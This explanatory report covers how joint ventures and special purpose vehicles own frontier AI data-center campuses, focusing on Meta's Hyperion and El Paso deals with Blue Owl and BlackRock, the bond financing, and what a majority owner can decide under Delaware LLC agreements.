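# Joint ventures and special purpose vehicles that own frontier AI data-center campuses

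## What an AI data-center campus consists of and who can own each part

An AI data-center campus is a site of one or more buildings, with its own power, cooling and network connections, where companies train AI models and run them for users. The largest campuses cost tens of billions of dollars. The company whose models run on a campus often owns little of it. Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, belongs to a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl has the larger share. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. So one party may own a campus, another may run it and a third may choose what to compute there, and each can decide, delay or stop different things.

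### The layers of a campus

The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes a data center as a blend of real estate, infrastructure and technology in *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026). Questions of control are easier to answer with a finer division into land and power, buildings and cooling, chips and network, the software that assigns jobs, and the training runs.

Developers, the companies that assemble sites and build on them, usually start with the land and a place in the queue for a grid connection. A site with secured power costs two to three times as much as a comparable site without it, according to a Mondaq article by the law firm A&O Shearman. The land and the power plant may have different owners. Some developers take a share in the company that builds the plant, while others sign a long contract with a power producer that owns it outright. VoltaGrid, for example, is to own and operate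 more than 2,300 megawatts of on-site generation that will supply Oracle's AI data centers.

Cleary Gottlieb estimates that a data center suitable for AI costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt as a shell and $21 million to $31 million per megawatt with servers installed. Hyperscalers, the few technology companies with the largest computing fleets (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and sometimes Oracle), run very large facilities mainly for their own work. At other sites, a landlord supplies a powered shell, which is a building with electricity but no computers, and the tenant installs its own. Hyperscalers often sign triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

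Most of the money goes into the chips and the network that joins them. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and permits, put the computing equipment at $5.4 billion of the Abilene campus's $7.8 billion total cost when two buildings were running. One campus can also have two power figures. At that stage, Epoch AI listed Abilene as able to draw 288 megawatts, with an IT capacity, the power available to the computing equipment, of 206 megawatts. Cleary Gottlieb puts a chip's life at about seven years, or as few as three on a more pessimistic view, and a building's at decades, so a landlord who supplies only the shell leaves much of the risk of obsolescence to whoever owns the chips. The chip owner is usually a company that rents out computing power, either a hyperscaler or one of the smaller AI cloud specialists known as neoclouds.

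CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that its software assigns machines to customers, schedules jobs, monitors hardware for failures, logs activity and keeps each customer's work separate. Customers use the same tools to schedule their own jobs, so they control what runs on the machines CoreWeave assigns them. Most customers sign multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which they pay for the agreed capacity whether or not they use it.

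The model developers are at the top. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. The margins of error are wide (roughly 1.3 to 2.2 million for OpenAI), but it is fairly clear that both companies rent nearly all of this computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use hardware that their parent companies own. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, now rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors.

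### How a vehicle holds a campus and its debts

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company that exists to hold one asset or project. The Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance regulators, wrote in its *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009) that a sponsor has such an entity set up, and that the entity does little except acquire and finance particular assets. An SPV raises money through equity and debt. Equity buys a share of the company and of whatever money is left after it has paid everyone else. Debt is a loan that the company must repay with interest.

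Suppose an SPV builds a campus for $10 billion, with $2 billion of equity from its sponsors and $8 billion from lenders. It leases the campus to a tenant and makes the loan payments from the rent. Then the tenant leaves, and the campus sells for only $7 billion. The sponsors lose their $2 billion, and the lenders lose $1 billion. The World Bank's *Project Finance* calls such loans "non-recourse" because the lenders have a claim only on the project's assets, not on the sponsors' other property.

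The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* makes a limited liability company's debts the company's alone, so its owners do not owe them merely because they own it. If the sponsor goes bankrupt, its creditors should also not be able to seize the SPV's assets, which the Joint Forum calls bankruptcy remoteness. A lender to a well-built SPV can therefore ignore most of what happens to the sponsor and focus on one building, one lease and one tenant.

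The parties can agree to give up part of the first barrier. The same section of the Delaware act lets an owner agree to be liable for the company's debts, and lenders often require credit support, meaning a guarantee from a stronger company. For example, Applied Digital (2026), the landlord of a campus in Ellendale, North Dakota, reported that it had moved its leases on two buildings, of 100 and 150 megawatts, from CoreWeave to an SPV that CoreWeave owns. CoreWeave's refinancing of the related debt received an A3 rating, which is investment grade, while CoreWeave itself had a BB rating, which is not. Although the SPV's debts are legally separate, CoreWeave gave guarantees on both leases that take effect if a specified event occurs, and it posted a $50 million letter of credit for one of the leases.

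A joint venture is a company with two or more owners and an agreement that divides funding, profit and decisions among them. It often owns a campus through an SPV. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* describes an arrangement in which a private investment firm takes the majority of a joint-venture holding company and a hyperscaler takes the minority. The holding company owns all of an SPV, which owns the campus. The hyperscaler usually bears the risk of delays and cost overruns and often leases the campus, so it may be the sponsor, part-owner, guarantor and sole customer at once.

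Equity shares are a poor guide to who runs such a venture. Under Delaware law, the venture's agreement can give some owners no vote or count votes in any way the parties choose. The investment firm Blackstone owns 80% of a $7 billion venture with the data-center company Digital Realty, but Digital Realty, which owns 20%, manages development and operations for a fee.

### Why companies use vehicles

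The most obvious reason for outside funding is the amount of money needed. Cleary Gottlieb reports that Morgan Stanley expects the world to spend $2.9 trillion on data centers through 2028, of which about $1.5 trillion must come from outside the hyperscalers' own cash flow. Bird & Bird's *GPU-Based Financing in the Global Data Center Market* says that even the largest technology companies either cannot or would rather not pay for all this from their own balance sheets.

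Companies that avoid borrowing directly for a campus do so largely to protect their credit ratings. Rating agencies and bond investors compare a company's debts with its earnings, so a company that borrows $30 billion for a campus immediately looks weaker to them. If a vehicle borrows the money instead, and accounting rules let the company leave that vehicle out of its accounts, the company reports rent spread over many years. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, calls this "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), meaning obligations that work much like debt but mostly sit outside the corporate balance sheet. The Financial Times counted more than $120 billion of data-center financing in such vehicles, about two-thirds of it for Oracle, according to EnterpriseAM's *Big Tech has pushed over USD 120 bn of AI data-center debt*.

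The obligations remain, and a company can lose track of them. Several market participants told the Joint Forum that, before the financial crisis that began in 2007, some senior managers had not known the full extent of their firms' commitments to their own vehicles. Those vehicles mostly held mortgages and other loans, so the parallel with data centers is loose, but the guarantees pose a similar problem because they have no visible cost until someone calls on them.

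The case that joint ventures speed up development is weaker. Bayarte and Bhargava (2026), in *Joint Ventures as the Operating System of AI Infrastructure*, argue that partners who combine power, land and money can have a site ready in 12 to 24 months, compared with more than 36 for ordinary development. They do not name any ventures that met that schedule, and they work for Ankura, a consulting firm that advises on joint ventures. They also concede that a venture can cause delays, because a long list of reserved matters (decisions that need a named investor's consent) may stall a budget or a financing.

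The same article classes half of a sample of 100 AI-infrastructure deals from 2021 to 2025 as joint ventures, though its text says "over half" of "more than 100". Announcements of all kinds of partnership rose from 7 in 2023 to 30 in 2024 and 56 in 2025. The article reports the 2024 jump as a 429% surge in joint ventures, but the increase was 329% (30 is 4.29 times 7), and the yearly figures cover all partnerships. Not all the joint ventures are campuses. Of the 51 that the article sorts by type, about half build data centers or computing platforms, and the rest include energy projects and chip-making alliances such as Intel's with TSMC. The article describes its list as incomplete, and the count gives a small deal the same weight as Hyperion. The count is decent evidence that joint ventures are a normal way to build AI infrastructure, but it doesn't measure how much of the world's computing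 power they own.

### Ownership, operation and the choice of work

Three terms distinguish the parties' roles. Formal ownership is legal title to a campus or its chips, or equity in the company that holds the title. Operational control is the power to decide what hardware goes in, who has access to it and how the site is run. Workload control is the power to decide which models the hardware trains or serves.

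An invented campus, Larch Creek, has a different company at each layer:

| Layer | Who owns it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Larch Creek SPV owns the land; a power producer owns the gas plant | The power producer runs the plant |
| Buildings and cooling | Larch Creek SPV (a pension fund has 80%, a developer 20%) | The developer, for a fee |
| Chips and network | A chip-leasing company | A cloud company, which rents both the building and the chips |
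| Software that assigns jobs | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Training runs | An AI lab owns its models and data | The lab, on capacity it has reserved for five years |

The lab has workload control, which means it can halt a training run and use the chips to answer customers' questions without anyone's permission, even though it owns neither the chips nor the buildings. The cloud company has most of the operational control. It decides when to replace servers and who gets an account, while the developer looks after the cooling. The pension fund has the largest claim on the buildings and the least involvement in what happens inside them. It can sell its stake, but the new owner would inherit the same tenant and lease.

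Several of these companies could still stop the lab's work. The power producer could shut down the plant, the chip-leasing company could repossess the hardware if the cloud company stopped paying, and the cloud company could lock the lab out. Each would probably breach its contract unless the contract gave it grounds. The ability to interrupt work is also much narrower than workload control, since none of the three could make the lab train a different model.

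Governments have taken most interest in the cloud company, which rents out the computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records of large customers, verify what those customers do and enforce rules against them, none of which requires owning the building. A data center outside the United States may also have local owners but a US operator that is subject to US law. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected 775 data-center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them, or 48% by investment value. The estimate is rough, because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

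People tracking the concentration of power over AI can misjudge who holds it if they rely on ownership records. The registered owner of a campus may be a fund with no say over training, while one lab may direct the work at several campuses with unrelated owners. Chip counts have the same weakness. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but they rent part of it to OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Epoch AI also credits some companies with hardware that a joint venture or SPV partly owns.

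## How Meta's Hyperion and El Paso campuses passed to outside owners

Meta began both campuses on its own, then brought in a majority owner for each during construction. At Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% in October 2025. At El Paso, Texas, funds managed by the investment firm BlackRock took 80% in July 2026. Meta kept 20% of each campus and will be the tenant of both. At both sites, a company on the investor's side borrowed most of the money.

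### What each side paid at Hyperion

Meta first contributed land and unfinished buildings to the joint venture (Meta, 2025). It had already classed them as "held for sale", an accounting label for property that a company expects to dispose of soon. Blue Owl's funds paid about $7 billion in cash into the venture, and Meta took out about $3 billion. This left Blue Owl's funds with 80% of the venture and Meta with 20%, and they committed to paying for construction in the same proportions. The whole project is expected to cost about $27 billion, so the funds' share would be about $21.6 billion and Meta's about $5.4 billion.

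Meta's announcement did not value the land and buildings it put in, but the other figures imply about $4.75 billion. If $7 billion bought 80% of the venture, the whole was worth $8.75 billion after the deal and Meta's 20% was worth $1.75 billion. Meta also took out $3 billion. The deal was therefore partly a sale, in which Meta recovered much of what it had already spent, and partly a way to pay for future construction.

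Meta's accounts fit this arithmetic. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first-quarter report to the US securities regulator, lists the company's stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025 and $2.37 billion three months later. The $540 million increase almost equals the $544 million that Meta spent on stakes in private companies that quarter, so Meta was probably already paying its share of the construction costs.

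Other sources give very different prices for Blue Owl's 80%. The Wall Street Journal reported about $3 billion, according to Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (2026), which the environmental law group filed with Louisiana's utility regulator. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* puts it at $23 billion. These figures seem to measure different things. The $3 billion is probably what Blue Owl's own investors put at risk, the $7 billion is what Blue Owl's side paid at the start, and the $23 billion is roughly what it will have paid by the end of construction. The Journal also valued Meta's stake at $1.3 billion, which is harder to reconcile with Meta's accounts.

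### Who owns Beignet

The evidence supports the following chain of companies at Hyperion:

1. Blue Owl's funds own Beignet Investor LLC, which sold the bonds.
2. Beignet Investor owns 80% of the joint venture, Project Beignet Holdings LLC, and Meta owns the other 20%.
3. The joint venture owns Laidley LLC, the company that Meta originally set up for the site.

Several accounts put Meta's 20% stake one level higher, in Beignet, the company that borrowed. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* describes Meta as part-owner of Beignet, and Fortune (2025) treats Beignet as the joint venture itself. Earthjustice's motion describes Beignet Investor both as a joint venture between Blue Owl and Meta and as the owner of an 80% stake alongside Meta's 20%. The difference matters to lenders and to anyone adding up Meta's debts, because if Meta owned part of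 Beignet, it would own part of the company that owes the bonds.

The companies closest to the deal describe it differently. *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025), from S&P Global Ratings, which rated the bonds, refers to debt that Beignet Investor issued "to finance its partnership with Meta Platforms". This wording implies that Beignet is one of the partners rather than the partnership itself. Meta likewise announced that the debt would fund part of the capital raised by Blue Owl, not capital raised by the venture.

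Meta almost certainly owns 20% of the venture and none of Beignet Investor, and its accounts also support this. At the end of March 2026, Meta put the most it could lose on the venture at $45.99 billion. That total has four parts: its $2.37 billion stake, $12.31 billion of lease commitments, a guarantee of the campus's value capped at about $28 billion, and the construction money it still has to pay. The first three amounts are published, which leaves about $3.3 billion for construction, give or take half a billion for rounding. Adding the existing stake gives about $5.7 billion, close to the $5.76 billion that Global Finance reports as Meta's share of construction funding. If the venture had sold the $27.3 billion of bonds itself, it could have paid for the whole project, and Meta would have had little reason to put in so much cash.

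The venture's name comes from the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026), a report for a Louisiana consumer group. The evidence about Laidley, the company at the bottom of the ownership chain, is a little thinner. Earthjustice's motion identifies Laidley as the company that was to build the data center and as the only customer in the power contract with the local utility, Entergy Louisiana. The motion cites S&P's rating report for the claim that Beignet now owns Laidley, which it would do indirectly, through the venture. Laidley probably also holds title to the land and buildings, though the power contract doesn't prove that.

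Beignet Investor registered in Delaware on August 20, 2025, the day the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three gas plants to power the site for Laidley, then a Meta subsidiary. Meta had backed Laidley's obligations under the power contract with a parent guarantee. Earthjustice, acting for the Alliance and the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that this guarantee now came from a company with "no connection" to the customer. It asked the commission to investigate, but the commission declined.

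Meta still owns a fifth of the venture and will be its tenant, and a change of owner does not by itself cancel a guarantee, so "no connection" is too strong. The registration date is good evidence that Blue Owl's side was preparing to buy while the case was open, though it doesn't show that Entergy knew about the deal. The commission approved the plants on the understanding that Meta owned the customer, which was no longer true two months later.

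### The money behind Blue Owl's 80%

Beignet Investor sold its $27.3 billion of bonds in October 2025, in what Fortune calls the largest private debt offering ever. Buyers received a yield of 6.58%, though CreditSights' *Convergence or Collision* gives 6.681%, possibly by mistake. The bonds run until May 2049, and Beignet repays the principal gradually, so it does not face one large payment at the end.

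The main lender was the bond manager PIMCO, according to *Meta, Blue Owl seal $30 bn private capital deal* (Arroyo and Benitez, 2025). BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, nine months before its funds became the majority owner at El Paso. The Alliance for Affordable Energy also lists a subsidiary of the insurer Prudential Financial among the large holders. Beignet sold the bonds privately to institutions, so it does not have to file the regular public reports required of companies with publicly traded bonds. Outsiders therefore have to piece the arrangement together from Meta's filings, rating agencies and the press.

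S&P, the only agency to rate the bonds, gave them an A+, one step below Meta's own rating. Fortune attributes the high grade to Meta's backing of the project but notes that the yield was closer to that of "junk" bonds, so buyers wanted to be paid for something the rating did not capture.

Arroyo and Benitez reported about $2.5 billion of equity alongside the bonds. If that is right, Blue Owl's side raised nearly $30 billion, more than 90% of it debt. This is $7 billion to $8 billion more than its share of the construction cost. Most of the excess probably goes to interest, about $1.8 billion a year, because Meta pays no rent until its leases start in 2029.

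Blue Owl's investors own 80% of the venture but are putting in perhaps half as much money as Meta, which owns 20% and is contributing more than $5 billion of its own. Bondholders are supplying the rest, which is the largest share of the funding, but own no equity in the campus.

### The same steps at El Paso

At El Paso, Meta (2026) did publish a value for its contribution. The company put in land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion, BlackRock's funds were to pay $4.9 billion in cash, and Meta was to take out about $1 billion. Its share of the venture is then:

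(2.3 − 1.0) / (2.3 + 4.9 − 1.0) = 1.3 / 6.2, or about 21%.

The extra percentage point comes from rounding. If Meta received $1.075 billion, which rounds to $1 billion, its share would be exactly 20%.

Reports describe the chain of ownership more clearly for El Paso than for Hyperion. According to Quartz (2026), the bond issuer is a holding company tied to BlackRock's 80% stake in Project Sopaipilla Holdings, and Meta owns the other 20%. BlackRock holds its stake through two subsidiaries, Global Infrastructure Management and HPS Investment Partners. Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, names the issuer as Sopaipilla Investor and describes it as the owner of BlackRock's stake. Hyperion's Beignet Investor and Project Beignet Holdings match these companies in name and function, which is one more reason to think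 Meta's Hyperion stake is in the venture, Project Beignet Holdings, rather than in the borrower, Beignet Investor.

Reports of the size of the El Paso bond sale range from $12.3 billion to $12.6 billion. The lower figure is the planned amount, reported in Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026). The sale then grew by about $273 million, according to The Business Times' *BlackRock raises US$12.5 billion of debt for Meta data centre*. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, puts the total at $12.6 billion.

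| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Date of deal | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Planned power | 2,064 megawatts | 960 megawatts |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Land and buildings from Meta | about $4.75 billion (implied) | about $2.3 billion |
| Investor's cash at the start | about $7 billion | about $4.9 billion |
| Cash taken out by Meta | about $3 billion | about $1 billion |
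| Borrower | Beignet Investor | Sopaipilla Investor |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion, due May 2049 | about $12.5 billion, due November 2048 |
| Yield at issue | 6.58% | about 7.5% |
| Ratings | A+ from S&P | A+ from S&P, AA- from Fitch |

The El Paso bonds had a second rating, and International Business Times UK's *Meta Pays 7.5% on $12.5 Billion Data Centre Debt* quotes an S&P analyst calling the arrangement "a very robust structure". Their interest rate was still almost one percentage point higher than that of the Hyperion bonds. Investors ordered about $20 billion of them, only 1.6 times the amount on offer, and the price did not improve during nearly a week of marketing. By then the Hyperion bonds had slipped to about 96 cents on the dollar. The most likely cause is the volume of similar debt, since AI companies had issued $270 billion of bonds by early July, almost double the total for all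 of 2025. Sopaipilla Investor owes the interest and is to pay it from Meta's rent.

Meta's accounts showed an early sign of the deal in March 2026, when the company reclassified $1.48 billion of land and unfinished buildings as held for sale. It expected to contribute them to a third party for joint development within a year. Meta did not name the site, but El Paso is the obvious candidate, since four more months of building could explain the rise to $2.3 billion.

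### What the ventures do not own

In both announcements, Meta said the ventures' budgets cover buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. It did not list servers or chips, and the size of the budgets suggests that they are indeed excluded. Hyperion's budget is about $13 million per megawatt and El Paso's is about $14.6 million. Both are near the top of Cleary Gottlieb's estimate for an empty shell and well below its estimate with servers installed. On the same estimates, filling Hyperion's 2,064 megawatts with computers would cost another $27 billion to $35 billion, at least as much as the venture's whole budget.

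Meta will almost certainly own those computers. At the end of March 2026, it had $106 billion of servers and network equipment on its books, before depreciation, and it has leased both campuses in full. However, it has not announced who will own the computers at either site, and it could still rent some from a separate vehicle. xAI was arranging to rent chips this way when Beignet sold its bonds.

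Blue Owl's and BlackRock's funds have bought most of the two campuses. If Meta, the tenant, owns the machines, neither campus can be used to train a model without Meta's equipment. Meta also manages construction and the finished properties for the ventures, so its staff remain on site in both phases.

The gas plants that supply Hyperion are outside the venture too. Entergy Louisiana is building the first three, with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts, to serve Laidley under a 15-year contract. The Alliance for Affordable Energy says Meta is responsible for the plants' costs during that period, but warns that other customers could have to pay if Meta leaves early.

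### The expansion of Hyperion and the search for more money

In July 2026 Louisiana's governor announced that Hyperion would grow to 5 gigawatts on more than 3,200 acres. Meta was adding $40 billion to the $10 billion it had committed in 2024, according to WWNO's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026). Biz New Orleans' *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Campus to $50B* specifies that the 5 gigawatts are IT capacity.

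The $50 billion total does not reliably show how much Meta itself will pay. The comparison with 2024 leaves out the October 2025 deal, which had already raised the budget to $27 billion and passed four-fifths of it to Blue Owl's side. The published figures don't make clear whether the new total includes the venture's buildings. If it does, more than $20 billion of the investment attributed to Meta is money from Blue Owl's investors and the bondholders; otherwise, the campus will cost about $77 billion.

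Ownership of the expansion is also unsettled. Neither news report mentions Blue Owl or any other outside investor in the expansion. S&P described the campus that Beignet was financing as 2,064 megawatts, roughly two-fifths of the new total, and Beignet raised its money for a $27 billion project. Meta most likely owns and is funding the additional buildings itself, as it did at first with both campuses. The joint venture would then own the first part of Hyperion and Meta the rest, and Meta would run its computers in both. But Meta's 2025 announcement gave the venture ownership of "the Hyperion data center campus" without defining the campus's boundaries, so Blue Owl may have some claim to later phases. Meta could also sell a share of the new buildings once they are further along.

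Entergy has asked regulators to approve ten more gas plants, along with solar power and batteries, for the enlarged site. Commission member Davante Lewis has objected that the state's accelerated review of a related $21.37 billion filing is too fast and lacks the usual safeguards.

Meta has been looking for further partners. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Meta executives had told bankers and fund managers the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, and that Meta was talking to Blackstone. Meta had also invited proposals for other property and energy projects. It does not appear to have announced a third venture of this kind by early December 2026.

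Meanwhile, Meta raised money directly in November by selling $15 billion of bonds, days after expanding plans for a share sale that could bring in $97.5 billion, according to The Standard's *Meta raises US$15 billion in five-part US bond sale*. Meta's own debt was $83.67 billion at the end of September. Beignet Investor and Sopaipilla Investor had borrowed about $40 billion more, almost half that amount, to finance buildings that only Meta has agreed to rent.

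## What a majority owner can decide under the venture agreements

Unless the owners agree otherwise in their company agreement, the Delaware Code gives management of a limited liability company to its owners in proportion to their shares of the profits. An owner with more than half of the profits, such as an 80% owner, can therefore run the company alone. Laidley and Beignet Investor are both Delaware limited liability companies, and the joint venture that links them very likely is too.

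Meta's filings and announcements describe some of the terms for Hyperion and El Paso, and suggest that Meta runs each campus for as long as it is the tenant, while the investors have the most say over what happens after it leaves. The agreements themselves do not appear to be public. In January 2026 Earthjustice asked Louisiana's utility regulator to subpoena any financing agreements between Meta and Blue Owl's side.

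### How a company agreement divides power

Under Delaware law, a company agreement can assign decisions to "managers", who do roughly the job of a corporation's directors. In a joint venture, each owner usually appoints some of the managers, who together form a board. The agreement may divide the managers into classes with different powers and give one class a separate vote on any subject, which is how a minority owner gets a veto.

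At Larch Creek, an invented campus, a pension fund owns 80% and a developer owns 20%. The fund appoints three managers and the developer appoints two, and most decisions need three votes, so the fund can choose an insurer or an auditor without the developer's support. But the agreement also lists reserved matters, such as selling the campus, taking on more debt or ending the developer's management contract, which need the vote of at least one of the developer's managers.

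If the agreement instead makes the developer the sole manager, the fund decides only the reserved matters, and its 80% stake is mainly a claim on profits.

The annual budget is often the most important reserved matter, because it limits what the operator can spend without further approval. If the partners can't agree on a new budget, many agreements keep the old one in force, with an allowance for inflation and unavoidable costs. A budget dispute therefore tends to leave the site running as before, which favors the current operator.

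Agreements commonly send a lasting deadlock to senior executives, then to a mediator, and finally to a forced sale between the partners. In one version of the sale, one partner names a price and the other must buy or sell at that price. If Larch Creek's fund values the company's equity at $2 billion, the developer has to sell its 20% for $400 million or buy the fund's 80% for $1.6 billion. A developer that can't raise $1.6 billion has to sell, even if the price is too low. Meta would be much better able to buy than most minority partners. If the partners leave out such a clause, a court is unlikely to supply one. Business Law Today quotes a Delaware ruling that freedom of contract lets parties adopt "contractual arrangements that do not work", especially when they distrust each other.

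Partners also restrict sales to outsiders. The Mondaq article lists the usual terms in data-center ventures: pre-emption, which gives the existing partner the first chance to buy; tag-along rights, which let a minority owner join a sale on the same terms; and drag-along rights, which let the majority force the minority to sell too. If Blue Owl's funds had a drag-along right, they might be able to sell all of Hyperion's venture, including Meta's 20%, to a Meta competitor. To prevent such a sale, a careful minority partner would ask for a list of forbidden buyers.

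An 80% owner can permanently give up day-to-day control. The Delaware Code lets owners and managers delegate any or all of their powers through a management agreement, and the delegation is irrevocable if the agreement states that it is. The company agreement also sets out how a manager loses the position and the penalties for poor performance. Operators often negotiate terms that let their partners remove them only for serious misconduct.

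### Duties that the partners can remove

Fiduciary duties are legal obligations to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. When a company agreement does not address them, Delaware courts impose duties of loyalty and care on the company's managers, according to Weil's *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement*. But section 18-1101 of the Delaware Code (2026) lets the agreement expand, restrict or eliminate these duties. The same section makes it state policy to give "maximum effect" to freedom of contract.

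Whether the agreement removes managers' duty of loyalty to the venture matters most when one of the owners is also the customer. Suppose a tenant owns 20% of the venture and asks for a cheaper lease. A manager the tenant appointed would normally owe loyalty to the venture and could not approve the discount just to help the tenant. If the agreement has removed that duty, the manager can vote for the tenant's benefit. The investor's appointees can likewise vote for the investor's benefit, so each side relies on its votes and contracts for protection.

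An agreement removes fiduciary duties only if its wording is "plain and unambiguous," as Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties* explains in its account of a 2021 ruling. Weil warns that partners who have clearly removed the duties can accidentally restore them through another clause. Partners also cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise in every such agreement. Courts use it only to fill gaps, in line with what the parties could reasonably expect from the written terms (Morris James, 2018). A majority owner that failed to negotiate a veto would be unlikely to get one this way.

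### The services that keep Meta in charge of the sites

Meta (2026) reported that it provides construction management, property management and administrative services to the Hyperion venture. It provides the same services at El Paso. The contracts do not appear to be public, but what these services usually involve gives a fair idea of what Meta does.

A construction manager picks and supervises contractors, keeps the schedule and checks the bills. The majority owner could in theory slow the work by refusing to pay, but both sides have committed to fund their shares of the planned cost, and most of the investors' money comes from bonds they have already sold. The investors would have more leverage if costs exceeded the budget and the venture needed their consent or cash. White & Case's account of similar ventures suggests that the technology company usually pays for overruns. If that is true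 here, Meta could pay for the extra work and continue building.

Administrative services normally include keeping the accounts and preparing reports for the owners, so much of what Blue Owl's and BlackRock's funds know about their campuses probably comes from Meta. The funds can hire engineers to check this information, and BlackRock did use outside technical advisers for the El Paso deal. But Delaware law fully protects managers who rely in good faith on reports from people they reasonably believe to be competent, so an investor's appointee has little legal reason to investigate further.

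The property manager runs the finished site, which usually means arranging maintenance and security and controlling access. Meta will do this job for the landlord while also being the only tenant, so it will handle its own complaints about problems such as a cooling failure. Meta expects 300 permanent jobs at El Paso, and most of those workers will probably report to Meta or its contractors. A property manager still works within a budget and a contract, so the owners may have to approve large repairs or a change of contractor.

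The clearest evidence of what the majority owner decides concerns remarketing, which means finding a new tenant or buyer after Meta leaves. In explaining its accounting for the Hyperion venture, Meta reported that it does not have the power to direct the decisions that matter most to the venture's finances. It identified these as remarketing decisions, including negotiations with future tenants and sales of individual buildings. Blue Owl's side presumably makes them, but they could also need both partners' consent, because Meta could have a veto over a sale without the power to arrange one. The whole campus would not need remarketing until Meta gives up its leases, which it can do in 2033 at the earliest.

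If Meta leaves before the bonds mature, Blue Owl must try to sell the campus, according to Catherine Kunkel, an energy consultant who cited S&P's rating report in testimony accompanying Earthjustice's motion. Blue Owl could probably choose the buyer and negotiate the price, but it might not be able to keep the campus empty and wait for a better market.

### Two ventures for comparison

Blackstone's venture with Digital Realty is a useful comparison because it also leaves operations to a 20% partner, but it doesn't show what Meta's agreements contain. Mondaq uses it as the model for ventures that fund a series of projects. The partners agree in advance on criteria such as location, minimum power capacity and how much space must have tenants before building starts, and often on a procedure for approving each project. The developer keeps operational control and earns fees and a performance-based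 share of profits. The investor has most of its influence before construction, when it can turn a project down.

Blue Owl and BlackRock had fewer choices to make because each bought into a single campus that was already under construction, with Meta as its tenant. Digital Realty rents space to other companies, so it shares Blackstone's interest in a high rent. Meta, however, pays the rent itself, and any increase costs it more as a tenant than it gets back as a 20% owner. Blue Owl and BlackRock therefore have a stronger reason than Blackstone to set out in writing the rent and the limits on the operator's spending.

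The Nautilus bitcoin-mining venture is a closer comparison for the division of computing power. TeraWulf, a mining company, reported in 2023 that it held 25% of the venture and its partner Cumulus held 75%. Every two weeks, the venture paid out its bitcoin according to the computing power each partner had contributed, after deducting each partner's share of power and operating costs and of cash reserves set by the board of managers. A partner with a quarter of the equity could therefore receive half the bitcoin if it supplied half the computing power. It seems almost certain that Meta owns the computers at its campuses. If so, its position is similar but more extreme, since it has 20% of the equity and receives all of the computing output.

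The Nautilus agreement is public because TeraWulf (2023) filed it with the US securities regulator. The filed version was the third since May 2021. Partners can rewrite these agreements quickly, so a leaked copy of Hyperion's original agreement might soon be out of date.

### Could the majority owner stop a training run?

If Blue Owl's funds wanted to stop Meta from training a model at Hyperion, the venture could not order the staff who schedule the work to stop, because they work for Meta. A vote of the venture's board could affect only the building, the lease or the electricity. This follows from what Meta has published, provided that Meta owns the computers.

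The lease might limit what Meta can do in the building. A permitted-use clause lists the activities a landlord allows, and one that allowed the operation of a data center would cover training any model. To object to a particular training run, Blue Owl's side would need a much narrower clause, or a general ban on illegal activity, which would apply only if the run broke a law. It would also have to know about the run, and an electricity meter shows how much power a building uses but not which model is being trained.

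Neither Meta's announcement of the Hyperion venture nor its later filing includes the permitted-use terms. Meta has said that its El Paso leases cover the use of the entire campus, and did not mention any limit on the work done there. Meta seems unlikely to give a landlord a veto over its AI research, but this is a guess about an unpublished clause.

Oracle's leases at another AI campus, in Michigan, let it sublet without the landlord's consent unless the new occupant is an affiliate of the landlord, according to the rating agency KBRA. This supports the guess a little, because a landlord that mostly can't choose who occupies its building is unlikely to have much say over what its occupants compute there.

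Meta probably also has a right to quiet enjoyment, which is the landlord's promise not to interfere with a tenant who keeps to the lease. Commercial leases commonly include this promise, and courts often read it into those that do not. If the venture locked Meta out without good cause, Meta could ask a court to restore its access and award damages. The promise may not bind a lender that seizes the building, so large tenants often ask lenders for a separate promise to let them stay. Meta mentions neither promise in its public descriptions of its leases. Hyperion's leases do not start until 2029, so if Meta installs computers before then, its rights will depend on what the partners agreed about early access.

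Physical interference would be faster than a lawsuit. If someone turned off the cooling, Meta would have to shut down its servers within minutes. But Meta, as property manager, controls access to the cooling equipment, so Blue Owl's side would first have to replace it in that role. The contracts are unpublished, so it is unclear whether an 80% owner can do that alone or needs proof of misconduct. Even then, the new manager would probably have no right to stop the run, because it would work for a landlord that had promised not to disturb its tenant.

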